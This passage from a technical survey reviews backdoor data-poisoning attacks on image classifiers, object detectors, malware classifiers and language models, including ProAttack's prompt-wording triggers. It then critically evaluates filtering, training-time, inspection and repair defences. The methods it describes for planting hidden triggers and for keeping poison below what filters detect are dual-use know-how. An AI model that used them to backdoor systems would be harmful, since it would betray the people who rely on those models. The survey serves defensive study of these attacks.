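| Sunglasses | Last layer | 99.3 | 88.6 | 95.2 | 98.2 |
| Sunglasses | Whole network | 99.5 | 65.8 | 99.1 | 99.3 |
| Fake beard | Last layer | 99.7 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 |
| Fake beard | Whole network | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Tennis ball | Last layer | 89.9 | 93.8 | 95.1 | 93.7 |
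| Tennis ball | Whole network | 73.0 | 26.9 | 75.3 | 59.2 |
| Phone | Last layer | 77.9 | 84.7 | 87.1 | 87.7 |
| Phone | Whole network | 56.4 | 2.2 | 61.5 | 32.2 |

The faces were easier to attack because sunglasses and beards are always in the same place on a face, whereas a tennis ball can appear anywhere and at any size. When the victim trained the whole network on the animal task, only gradient matching beat mislabelled photographs, by 2.3 and 5.1 points, and the results of individual runs varied by about as much. Dao and colleagues nevertheless write that their attack consistently beats mislabelled photographs on this task.

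Even that small lead may come from how they measured it. They used half of the source-class trigger photographs to compute the noise, then tested the attack on all of them. If gradient matching succeeded on every photograph in that half, its total of 75.3% for the tennis ball would mean about 51% on the other half, and its total of 61.5% for the phone would mean 23%. The rates on new photographs are probably higher than these minimums, but the table doesn't give them. The attack with mislabelled photographs most likely trained on only about 30 of the test photographs, so the overlap helped it much less.

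The comparison with older hidden-trigger attacks is more convincing, since those presumably had the same advantage. When the whole network was trained, gradient matching reached 74.2% for the tennis ball and 65.5% for the phone, compared with 62.9% and 51.1% for Sleeper Agent. The attack of Saha and colleagues stayed near zero. Gradient matching and Sleeper Agent have the same basic objective, so much of the gain probably comes from refinements such as using proxies from different stages of training.

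The number of poisoned images still mattered greatly. In a separate test with the tennis ball, gradient matching reached 16.5% when the attacker poisoned 2.5% of the target class (about seven images), 64.6% at 10%, and 93.2% at 30%.

The study's attack does not require editing images at test time, but it makes the strong assumption that the attacker has the training set and photographs of the source class with the object, and knows the victim's architecture. When the proxy had a different architecture from the victim, the ASR never exceeded 2.4%. Using a group of proxies that covered all four tested architectures raised the ASR to between 87% and 94% for the three convolutional networks and 37% for a small transformer. But each victim's architecture was in the group, so the group was not tested against an architecture it lacked. The backdoor also has to work for only one source class, such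 as cats.

### A spatial relation as the trigger

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and names its class. *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) uses the position of one box relative to another as a trigger for detectors. In the main example, the trigger is a person holding an umbrella overhead. The attacker changes only the annotations, not the pictures, either relabeling the person as "stop sign" or deleting the person's box. Someone the victim hires to label data could therefore carry out the attack.

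The researchers found 1,779 suitable pictures among the 118,287 training images of MS-COCO, a standard detection dataset, and poisoned all of them, or 1.5% of the training set. They fine-tuned two versions of YOLO, a widely used detector, and filmed six videos of people with umbrellas in different light, from all sides and at distances of 1 to 17 metres. Average success over these videos was between 98.8% and 99.7%. In three more videos, where the umbrella moved, the averages were 95.4% to 98.0%. The backdoor also activated in 0.5% to 3.9% of the frames without a valid trigger, mostly when the umbrella was nearly in position.

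This kind of trigger could plausibly survive changes of light and angle, because the detector can already recognise people and umbrellas in many conditions and the poisoned pictures show thousands of different examples. But the paper tests no ordinary object trigger on the same videos, so it doesn't establish that a spatial relation is more robust. The videos also provide limited evidence, since their 17,100 frames amount to less than five minutes of film at 60 frames per second, and neighbouring frames are almost identical.

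In a test with one detector and one video, the ASR levelled off once the poisoning rate exceeded about 0.9%. Zhao, Lang and colleagues treat this rate as the minimum for an effective attack, but a plateau only shows where more poison stops helping, and an attack can be harmful well below that rate. The test also doesn't show that the attacker needs a fixed share of the data, because the size of the training set never changed. On MS-COCO, 0.9% is about 1,060 images, which is not a small number of poisoned samples. The attack doesn't require altered images, but it depends on wrong labels and on a scene that already occurs often enough in the victim's data.

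### Malware classifiers

Malware classifiers learn from features of programs, such as properties of a file's header. In a clean-label attack, the attacker sets certain features to fixed values in some harmless training programs, which keep their "benign" label. The trained classifier should then mistake malware with the same values for harmless programs. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of choosing the values while keeping the features the same.

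The experiments measured both effectiveness and detectability. Here the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered malware that a clean model catches but the backdoored model passes. Detectability is poison recall, the share of poisoned samples that a filter finds before training. The main filter, Isolation Forest, looks for data points that are easy to separate from the rest. The experiments used two datasets, EMBER 2018 and the 64-bit Windows programs in EMBER 2024, with a poisoning rate of 1%.

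Rare values made the strongest triggers but also the easiest to detect. They gave an ASR of 97.9% on the older collection and 99.1% on the newer one, and the filter found every poisoned sample in both. When the values often occurred together in benign programs, the ASR was 86.9% and 72.3%, and the filter found 0.0% and 2.6% of the poisoned samples. The filter was set to flag 2% of the data, so against these triggers it did little or no better than random flagging, which would have found about 2% of the poisoned samples.

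The trade-off is not strict. Another method that considered which values occur together had an ASR of 98.9% on the newer collection, while the filter found 10.3% of the poison. On the older collection, the method's ASR was 79.3%, but with a standard deviation of 19 points over three runs.

All these results come from attacks that poisoned benign programs resembling malware. When the programs were chosen at random, rare values gave an ASR of 15.7% on the newer collection, down from 99.1%. As with images, poisoned samples in a clean-label attack seem to work best when their content fits their label poorly. Utomo and colleagues conclude that sample selection and the choice of trigger values are complementary, since sample selection greatly strengthens the attack and the trigger values still determine how easily a filter finds it.

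An ASR measured without the filter can be very misleading here, because a victim who removes all the poison trains a clean model. The paper doesn't report the ASR after filtering and retraining, which would be more useful. The study doesn't use images, but its classifier is a set of decision trees, not a deep network. The attacker also uses the full training data to choose the trigger. The researchers changed only the feature lists and never built a working program with the trigger, which may be harder because changing a program can break it.

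### Prompts as triggers

Text attacks often insert an odd word or sentence, which a reader may notice. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) used a language model to produce more natural poisoned texts, and kept those that a clean classifier rated least typical of the target class. In *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2023) proposed ProAttack, which needs no insertion. Some language models classify a text after reading a prompt such as "What is the sentiment of the following sentence?" In ProAttack, the attacker uses one wording of the prompt for some training texts from the target class and a different wording for all the other texts. The labels stay correct, and the first wording becomes the trigger.

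The claim that six poisoned samples are enough comes from tests with very small training sets of 16 examples per class, or 24 for one dataset. On SST-2, which has two classes, six samples are 19% of the training set and more than a third of the target class. That poisoning rate is higher than in almost any image experiment described earlier.

GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, had an ASR between 95% and 97% with six samples on four of the five datasets. For the fifth, a set of film reviews called MR, the paper's text gives an ASR over 95%, but the table gives 63.8%. With BERT, six samples gave an ASR between 78% and 99%. Accuracy on clean texts also fell in some cases. On SST-2, GPT-Neo scored 75.6% after the attack, compared with 82.9% when it trained with an ordinary prompt and no poison.

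The count of six also depends on every other training text having a different prompt, which is why the trigger wording predicts the target class so well. An attacker who supplies six texts can't normally control the other prompts, although the victim might happen to use another wording throughout. Six texts with an unfamiliar prompt might then be easy to spot in a set of 32.

Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* (March 2026) describes a newer study of ProAttack that repeats the figure of six poisoned samples for some settings and extends the attack to summaries of radiology reports. The study's first author, Zhao Shuai, told the site that people often adopt shared prompt templates, which an attacker could manipulate. This is a plausible route into a working system, but the article reports no case of its use. ProAttack needs no foreign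 trigger and very few poisoned examples, but its evaluation still uses the standard classification datasets, and it assumes the attacker controls how the victim's prompts differ.

### Models that choose their own training data

In active learning, the model helps to decide what it learns from. It starts with a large pool of unlabelled examples, picks those that look most informative, and has people label only these. A common rule is to pick the examples about which the model is least certain. One measure of uncertainty is entropy,

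H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the model's probabilities for the classes. With two classes, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 0.69, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33, so the model would ask for a label for the first example.

Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, showed that an attacker can exploit this rule. Their attack starts with target-class images the model is already uncertain about, adds a trigger, and searches for small changes in noise, blur or brightness that raise the uncertainty further. People then give the images their correct labels, so the attack is clean-label.

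In the CIFAR-10 test, the pool held about 10,000 corrupted images, 50 of them poisoned with the SIG trigger. Over ten rounds, 1,000 images were selected for labelling. Random selection picked 9% of the poisoned images, while selection by entropy picked 89%, or about 45. Entropy selection therefore raised the share of poisoned images from 0.5% of the pool to about 4.5% of the newly labelled data. The final ASR was 16.4% with random selection, 43.7% with entropy and 48.2% with a rule that picks the images whose most likely class has the lowest probability.

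The abstract's figure of 94% comes from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, at twice the poisoning rate. Random selection reached 84.4% there, so the selection rule added only about ten points. The label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues stayed at 10% on SVHN even when the model trained on all the poison from the start. A constant 10% with ten classes suggests that the ASR counts test images that already belong to the target class. If so, all these rates are somewhat too high, and 48.2% would be about 42% by the usual definition.

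Zhi and colleagues call the poisoned images undetectable to human annotators but report no test with people. Nearly all the poisoned images that the model selected for labeling were in the first round, which had only 100 images. About 45 of those would have come from one class and carried the same striped pattern, which an annotator might well notice.

The study does not assume that the victim trains on the whole collection, but its attack requires the parameters of the victim's current model. When the researchers prepared the images with a different model, selection rates and attack success fell to about the level of random choice, even if the two models differed only in their random starting values. Two equally accurate models can be uncertain about different images. The attack is therefore most plausible where the model is public or an insider has access to it.

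## What defences achieve against attacks with few poisoned samples

Nearly all the success rates so far were measured against victims who trained on their data as they received it. A victim who expects poisoning can filter the training data, change the training so that the network doesn't learn the backdoor, inspect the finished model, or repair it. Someone who buys or downloads a finished model can only inspect or repair it.

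Fewer poisoned samples leave a fainter trace in the data and the model, which makes defence harder. However, they may also create a weaker backdoor, which is easier to remove.

### Filtering the training data

Filters usually compare images by their features, the values that a network computes just before it picks a class. Images of frogs that an attacker has labelled "bird" may form a group apart from real birds, because they show frogs and share a trigger. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) compares its own filter with several that rely on this separation. Activation clustering splits the images in each class into two groups by their features and discards the smaller group. SPECTRE rescales the features to bring out directions in which poisoned samples deviate from clean ones, then removes the images that stand out most.

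Small groups of poisoned images are hard to find this way. If a share p of a class lies at a distance d from the rest in some direction, it adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance in that direction. If 500 of the 5,000 images in a CIFAR-10 class are poisoned, they add 0.09d². If only 20 are poisoned, they add about 0.004d², and would have to lie almost five times as far out to add as much variance as the 500.

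The separation also depends on the network that supplies the features. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, plotted the features of images with the BadNets patch. In a network already trained on ImageNet, the poisoned images formed a fairly isolated group, but in one that started from random parameters, they were mixed with the clean images.

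SAGE doesn't look for outliers. An expert first verifies a few images from the suspect dataset, some clean and some poisoned, and the filter compares every other image with those. The default set for CIFAR-10 has 22 images, two clean ones from each class and two poisoned ones. The score of an image x is

Σ over verified poisoned images j exp(τ · cos(x, j)) / Σ over all verified images j exp(τ · cos(x, j))

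where cos(x, j) is the cosine similarity between the features of the two images, and τ sets how much the most similar images dominate. SAGE removes x if the score is at least 0.5.

Clean references outnumber poisoned ones ten to one, so SAGE removes an image only if it is much more similar to the poisoned references than to the clean ones. An image with a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned references and 0.6 to all the clean ones scores 0.83 when τ is 13 and is removed, but it scores only 0.22 when τ is 3.5 and is kept. The paper's appendix gives values of τ close to both of these for what appears to be the same final set-up, so it isn't clear how strict the tested filter was.

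Han and colleagues tested SAGE on clean-label attacks that poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 images, which is 1% of the training set and 10% of the target class. Three of the attacks used the hard-sample selection from *Wicked Oddities*. The table shows the ASR in per cent after the victim trained on the filtered data. FLARE is a filter that uses features from all of a network's layers.

| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | FLARE |
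|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2 | 13.1 | 4.3 | 12.4 | 4.5 |
| BadNets, selected images | 89.7 | 27.2 | 89.2 | 89.6 | 7.0 |
| Blended, selected images | 93.8 | 46.2 | 93.8 | 56.1 | 10.2 |
| SIG, selected images | 93.7 | 34.0 | 93.8 | 76.1 | 7.2 |

FLARE's low attack success rates are of little use, because the models trained on its output had a benign accuracy of only 46% to 55%. With SAGE, accuracy stayed between 93% and 95%. Han and colleagues overstate SAGE's success when they call it the only defence in their tests that suppressed the backdoor attacks without discarding too much data. Blended still succeeded almost half the time, and activation clustering did better than SAGE against Narcissus while lowering accuracy by less than three points.

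Counts of discarded images are reported only for a different kind of attack, which makes a model misclassify one chosen image and uses no trigger. Against that attack, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average, but between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean. Even that recall may not be enough against an efficient backdoor. If a filter missed 20 of 500 poisoned samples, the older attacks would rarely succeed with those 20, but Checkerboard needed no more than 20.

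### Training without learning the backdoor

A network tends to learn a trigger early in training. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. For all nine attacks they tried, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones in the first few epochs. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. They argue that attackers can't easily avoid this, because a trigger that the network learns slowly would need more poisoned samples.

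Simply removing images with a low loss works badly, since many clean images are easy too. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) therefore widens the gap before it picks any images. For the first 20 epochs it replaces the loss ℓ of each image with

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

with γ at 0.5. An image with a loss of 0.8 contributes 0.8, and training lowers it as usual. An image with a loss of 0.3 contributes −0.3, so training pushes its loss back up towards 0.5. Clean images hover around the threshold, while poisoned ones tend to fall through it because the network learns them so quickly. ABL then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss. In a BadNets test with 10% poison, all the images it set aside were poisoned, compared with 26% when it used the ordinary loss.

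The network trains on the whole dataset for another 60 epochs to recover its accuracy. In the last 20 epochs, ABL maximises the loss on the images it set aside and minimises it on the rest, which breaks the link between the trigger and the target class. The table gives the ASR in per cent on CIFAR-10 at two poisoning rates. The trigger in the Dynamic attack differs from image to image.

| Attack | Labels | 10% poisoned, no defence | 10% poisoned, ABL | 1% poisoned, no defence | 1% poisoned, ABL |
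|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Wrong | 100 | 3.0 | 99.5 | 3.0 |
| Blended | Wrong | 100 | 16.2 | 99.5 | 8.6 |
| Dynamic | Wrong | 100 | 18.5 | 99.9 | 13.4 |
| SIG | Correct | 99.5 | 0.1 | 62.1 | 0.0 |
| Label-consistent | Correct | 99.8 | 0.0 | 54.4 | 0.0 |

The loss on BadNets images fell more slowly at a 1% poisoning rate than at 5% or 10%, so the signal was weaker, but ABL worked as well or better at the lower rate. This is probably partly because the 500 images it sets aside can include all the poisoned images at 1% but only a tenth of them at 10%. The clean-label attacks were also weaker at the lower rate even without ABL.

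This advantage would not last at much lower counts. With 20 poisoned samples, at least 480 of the 500 images that ABL sets aside would be clean, so the final stage would mostly unlearn clean images. A defender could set aside fewer images, but wouldn't know how many to choose. The lowest poisoning rate that Li, Koren and colleagues defended against was 1%.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues use the same early learning differently, by adding a decoy alongside the main network. The decoy is a shallow branch of two or three convolutional blocks that runs from the input straight to the classifier. In a trial with both branches weighted equally, the decoy had a higher ASR and a lower benign accuracy than the main branch in the first epochs. A small branch can learn the simple pattern that poisoned images share, but distinguishing classes such as birds and frogs takes a deeper one. After training, the defender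 deletes the decoy, which ideally removes the backdoor too.

The main branch would eventually learn the trigger too, so extra loss terms push the two branches towards different features and different predictions. Each image's final prediction is an average of the two branches' predictions, with more weight on the more uncertain branch. If the decoy's entropy is 0.1 and the main branch's is 0.9, the main branch gets 90% of the weight. This lets the main branch learn easy clean images that the decoy learned first. On poisoned images, the extra loss terms drive the main branch towards a confident answer other than the target class, so its weight falls and the target-class prediction comes from the decoy.

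A low ASR doesn't mean that the model now classifies triggered images correctly. In one BadNets example, the main branch predicted with near certainty a class that was neither the target nor the true one.

With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the defence kept ASR below 2% for all ten attacks, six dirty-label and four clean-label. Average benign accuracy was 93.4%, compared with 94.5% without the defence. Training a smaller network took about 27% longer than usual. But the default poisoning rate was 10%, and the researchers poisoned half of the target class for SIG and the label-consistent attack because smaller amounts didn't work well. With a tenth of the class poisoned and no defence, those two attacks reached an ASR of only 48.2% and 1.8%, respectively.

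At a 1% poisoning rate, the dirty-label attacks still failed against the decoy, but benign accuracy was lower than usual for BadNets and Blended. Zhu, Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the decoy also capturing some ordinary features that are easy to learn, because a weak backdoor is harder to tell apart from them.

The size of the decoy is a bigger worry. Against WaNet, the image-warping trigger, the standard decoy left an ASR of 1.3%, but removing one block from the decoy raised this to 81.7%, and adding one raised it to 80.4%. Size made little difference against BadNets and Blended. A defender cannot check the choice beforehand, because the right size depends on an attack that may not be present. Three attacks designed with knowledge of the defence each ended with an ASR of 2% or less.

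### Inspecting the finished model

Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class t it searches for a mask m, with values between 0 and 1, and a pattern p that send clean images from the other classes to t when it changes each image x to

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

The search also penalises large masks. Making a model classify a frog as a bird normally requires changing much of the picture, but if the model has a backdoor to "bird", a small patch is enough. A class with an unusually small mask is therefore suspect.

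The comparison between classes fails when some clean class is also easy to reach, or when the trigger is weak compared with the ordinary features of the target class. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) addresses this by suppressing the ordinary features during the search. The argument is easiest to follow for a linear classifier, where the highest score any input of length 1 can get for a class equals the length of that class's weight vector.

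Suppose each class has a vector of two weights, the first on the class's own content and the second on the trigger. A clean class with distinctive content might have the vector (5, 0) and the target class (4, 2). If each class's score is the length of its vector, the clean class scores 5 and the target class about 4.5, so the clean class looks more suspicious. If the search can use only inputs with no content from the class being tested, the scores drop to 0 and 2, and the target class has the higher score.

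In a deep network, the method uses ten clean images per class to learn which features identify that class. It then penalizes the detector's search when it produces similar features. The penalty can be added to several detectors, including Neural Cleanse and MMBD, which looks for the input that a model assigns to a class by the widest margin.

Yang, Miller and Kesidis tested the detectors at roughly the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still reached an ASR of around 90% or more. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 in per cent. A detection counts only if the method also identifies the right target class. The first row gives the share of clean models that each method correctly classified as clean. "CSO" marks the versions with the new penalty. The chessboard trigger changes every pixel by at most 3/255, and Bpp reduces the number of colour shades.

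| Attack | Poisoning rate | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse, CSO | MMBD | MMBD, CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72 | 70 | 86 | 96 |
| BadNets | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 82 | 92 |
| Chessboard | 0.5% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bpp | 1% | 0 | 18 | 0 | 36 |
| Blended patch | 5% | 82 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| WaNet | 5% | 26 | 54 | 90 | 88 |
| Label-consistent | 5% | 0 | 4 | 30 | 76 |

The penalty helped in most cases, although each figure comes from only ten models, which the researchers scanned five times each. False alarms remain a serious problem for anyone who screens many models. At these rates, if one model in a hundred had a BadNets backdoor, Neural Cleanse would flag about 31 clean models for every true detection, and MMBD with the penalty would flag about four.

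### Repairing a model

Fine-pruning relies on some neurons responding mainly to the trigger, as Gu and colleagues saw in their traffic-sign network. The defender runs clean images through the model, removes the least active neurons, and trains the model a little further on clean data. The method fails if the neurons that respond to the trigger also serve the ordinary task, because pruning them would reduce accuracy on clean images.

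Zhu, Wang and colleagues compared repair methods with defences that act during training, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the ASR in per cent for six of their ten attacks. NAD, another repair method, fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data, then trains the original to imitate the copy's internal activity. Both repair methods were given clean images amounting to 5% of the data. PCBA, a clean-label attack by Wu, Sun and colleagues, combines sample selection with adapted triggers.

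| Attack | Labels | No defence | Fine-pruning | NAD | ABL | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Wrong | 100 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Blended | Wrong | 99.8 | 10.6 | 1.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| SIG | Correct | 64.8 | 38.0 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| Label-consistent | Correct | 94.7 | 6.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Narcissus | Correct | 99.4 | 50.4 | 32.8 | 41.7 | 0.3 |
| PCBA | Correct | 99.9 | 65.4 | 29.2 | 62.5 | 0.0 |

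Across all ten attacks, the average attack success rate after fine-pruning was 7.7% for dirty-label attacks and 40.0% for clean-label attacks. After NAD, the averages were 5.8% and 17.0%. Most of the difference comes from Narcissus and PCBA, the two newest clean-label attacks, so it may be due to better triggers as much as to correct labels.

These numbers also depend heavily on who runs the defence. On GTSRB, with the same network and a 10% poisoning rate, Li, Koren and colleagues measured a 99.6% success rate for BadNets after fine-pruning, while Zhu, Wang and colleagues measured 0.2%. The gap was reversed for ABL on CIFAR-10, though the networks differed. ABL's developers reduced the Dynamic attack's success rate to 18.5%, while their competitors, using ResNet-18, still measured 94.2%.

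Inspecting a model for a backdoor can help to repair it. Li, Koren and colleagues used Neural Cleanse with 500 clean images to reconstruct triggers from backdoored models, then applied the unlearning stage of ABL to images with those triggers. This left an ASR of 0.1% for BadNets and 3.2% for SIG. The repair can only work when the reconstruction succeeds, and Neural Cleanse never identified the label-consistent backdoor at the low poisoning rates in the last table of detectors.

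Li and colleagues, who designed the CLIP-based triggers, ran what they call preliminary tests of them against pruning, Neural Cleanse and FST, a repair method that fine-tunes a model while pushing its last layer away from the poisoned weights. All three defences act on a trained model, so the results don't show how well the attack would work against filters or training methods such as ABL, which act on the poisoned data.

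### Few samples, faint triggers and detection

For a given trigger, an attack with fewer poisoned samples can be harder to detect, though a small number doesn't guarantee this. UNICORN, another method that reconstructs triggers, achieved 95% detection of BadNets at a 5% poisoning rate in its original paper, but 54% at 0.1% in tests by Yang, Miller and Kesidis. The corresponding figures for BTI-DBF were 100% and 72%, and the threshold that gave 72% also flagged every clean model. These comparisons are between papers, but Yang, Miller and Kesidis also found that MMBD did much better at higher poisoning rates.

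The number of poisoned samples is a poor guide to how easily defences detect different attacks. Neural Cleanse found the BadNets backdoor in 90% of trials with 50 poisoned images, but never found the label-consistent backdoor with 2,500. Yang, Miller and Kesidis also tested an attack that adds images from other classes, with the trigger but correctly labelled, so that the backdoor responds to only one source class. This attack needs more poisoned samples, yet MMBD with the penalty detected BadNets less often, with the rate falling from 96% to 70%.

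Faint triggers can also be detected. The chessboard trigger is practically invisible, but Neural Cleanse and MMBD both found it every time when it worked on all classes of CIFAR-10. It closely resembles the Checkerboard trigger, which needs only 20 correctly labelled samples, so one of the most sample-efficient attacks may be fairly easy to find by inspecting the model. This is a guess based on a dirty-label test with 250 images, and on GTSRB plain MMBD found the chessboard in only 10% of trials. In the malware experiments of Utomo and colleagues, a filter found either all or almost none of the poisoned samples at the same poisoning rate, depending on the trigger values.

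Efficiency can even make an attack easier to defend against. Li, Koren and colleagues found that the loss fell fastest for the strongest attacks, and a trigger that a network learns from a handful of samples is probably also learned quickly. Sample selection may counteract this, because images that are hard to classify start with a high loss, and FUS keeps the poisoned samples that the network forgets. Both kinds of sample might be slower to reach the low losses that ABL uses to detect poison. Neither ABL nor the decoy has been tested against FUS. The decoy's success against PCBA is mildly reassuring, but that test used far more poison than the attack requires.

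### What defence papers leave untested

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published from 2018 to 2025. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet. The vast majority of defences were tested only against dirty-label attacks, mostly with simple visible patches, and almost none were tested against an attacker who knew about the defence. The papers seldom reported running time or memory use.

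Nearly 60% of the defences act on a finished model, 33% act during training, and fewer than 5% filter or otherwise prepare the data beforehand, although Abad and colleagues consider it more effective to stop an attack at the earlier stages. They ran over 3,000 experiments with five attacks. The results varied greatly with the set-up, and some defences did much worse on harder datasets than their authors had claimed.

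The newer defences fill some of these gaps. SAGE, the decoy and the new inspection penalty were all tested against clean-label attacks, and the last two were also tested against attackers who knew about them. Han and colleagues describe ways to attack SAGE, such as making the poisoned samples less alike, but didn't try them. Low poison counts remain the largest gap. On CIFAR-10, the smallest attack in any of these tests used 50 images, with wrong labels and a plain patch, and the smallest clean-label attack tested against SAGE used 500. Narcissus and Checkerboard need only about 20 to 25 images, and no result here shows how well any of these defences would work against them at that size.

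### Source records and verified subsets

Many defences assume that the victim has some images known to be clean. Confirming that images are clean is hard because clean-label poison can look like ordinary data. In a study that Han and colleagues cite, 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images whose labels were correct. The same study found that five defences that rely on a clean set failed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned.

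A low poison count makes it easier for the defender to collect clean examples. If the attacker had poisoned 500 images in CIFAR-10, a random sample of 1,000 would contain ten poisoned ones on average. With only 20 poisoned, the sample would contain none about two times in three. The clean examples must also cover every class. When Han and colleagues drew them without regard to class, SAGE wrongly removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200.

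SAGE also needs samples confirmed to be poisoned, which are harder to find when there are fewer of them in the dataset. The researchers already knew which samples were poisoned and took their two examples from those. A defender who could recognise every poisoned image would have to check about 200 random images to find two of 500 poisoned samples, and about 4,800 to find two of 20. A defender who missed 86% of poisoned images would recognise fewer than three of those 20, even after checking the entire dataset.

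Recording who supplied each image can narrow the search, at least when the attacker controls only one source. If all 20 poisoned samples came from a contributor of 500 images, they would make up 4% of that contribution instead of 0.04% of the dataset, and the perfect inspector would find two after checking about 48 of the contributor's images. The victim has to keep these records from the beginning and needs some reason to suspect that contributor first. The records help less when the attacker contributes under several names. The file hashes that Carlini and colleagues recommended don't help if an image was poisoned before its hash was recorded, because they can only reveal later changes.
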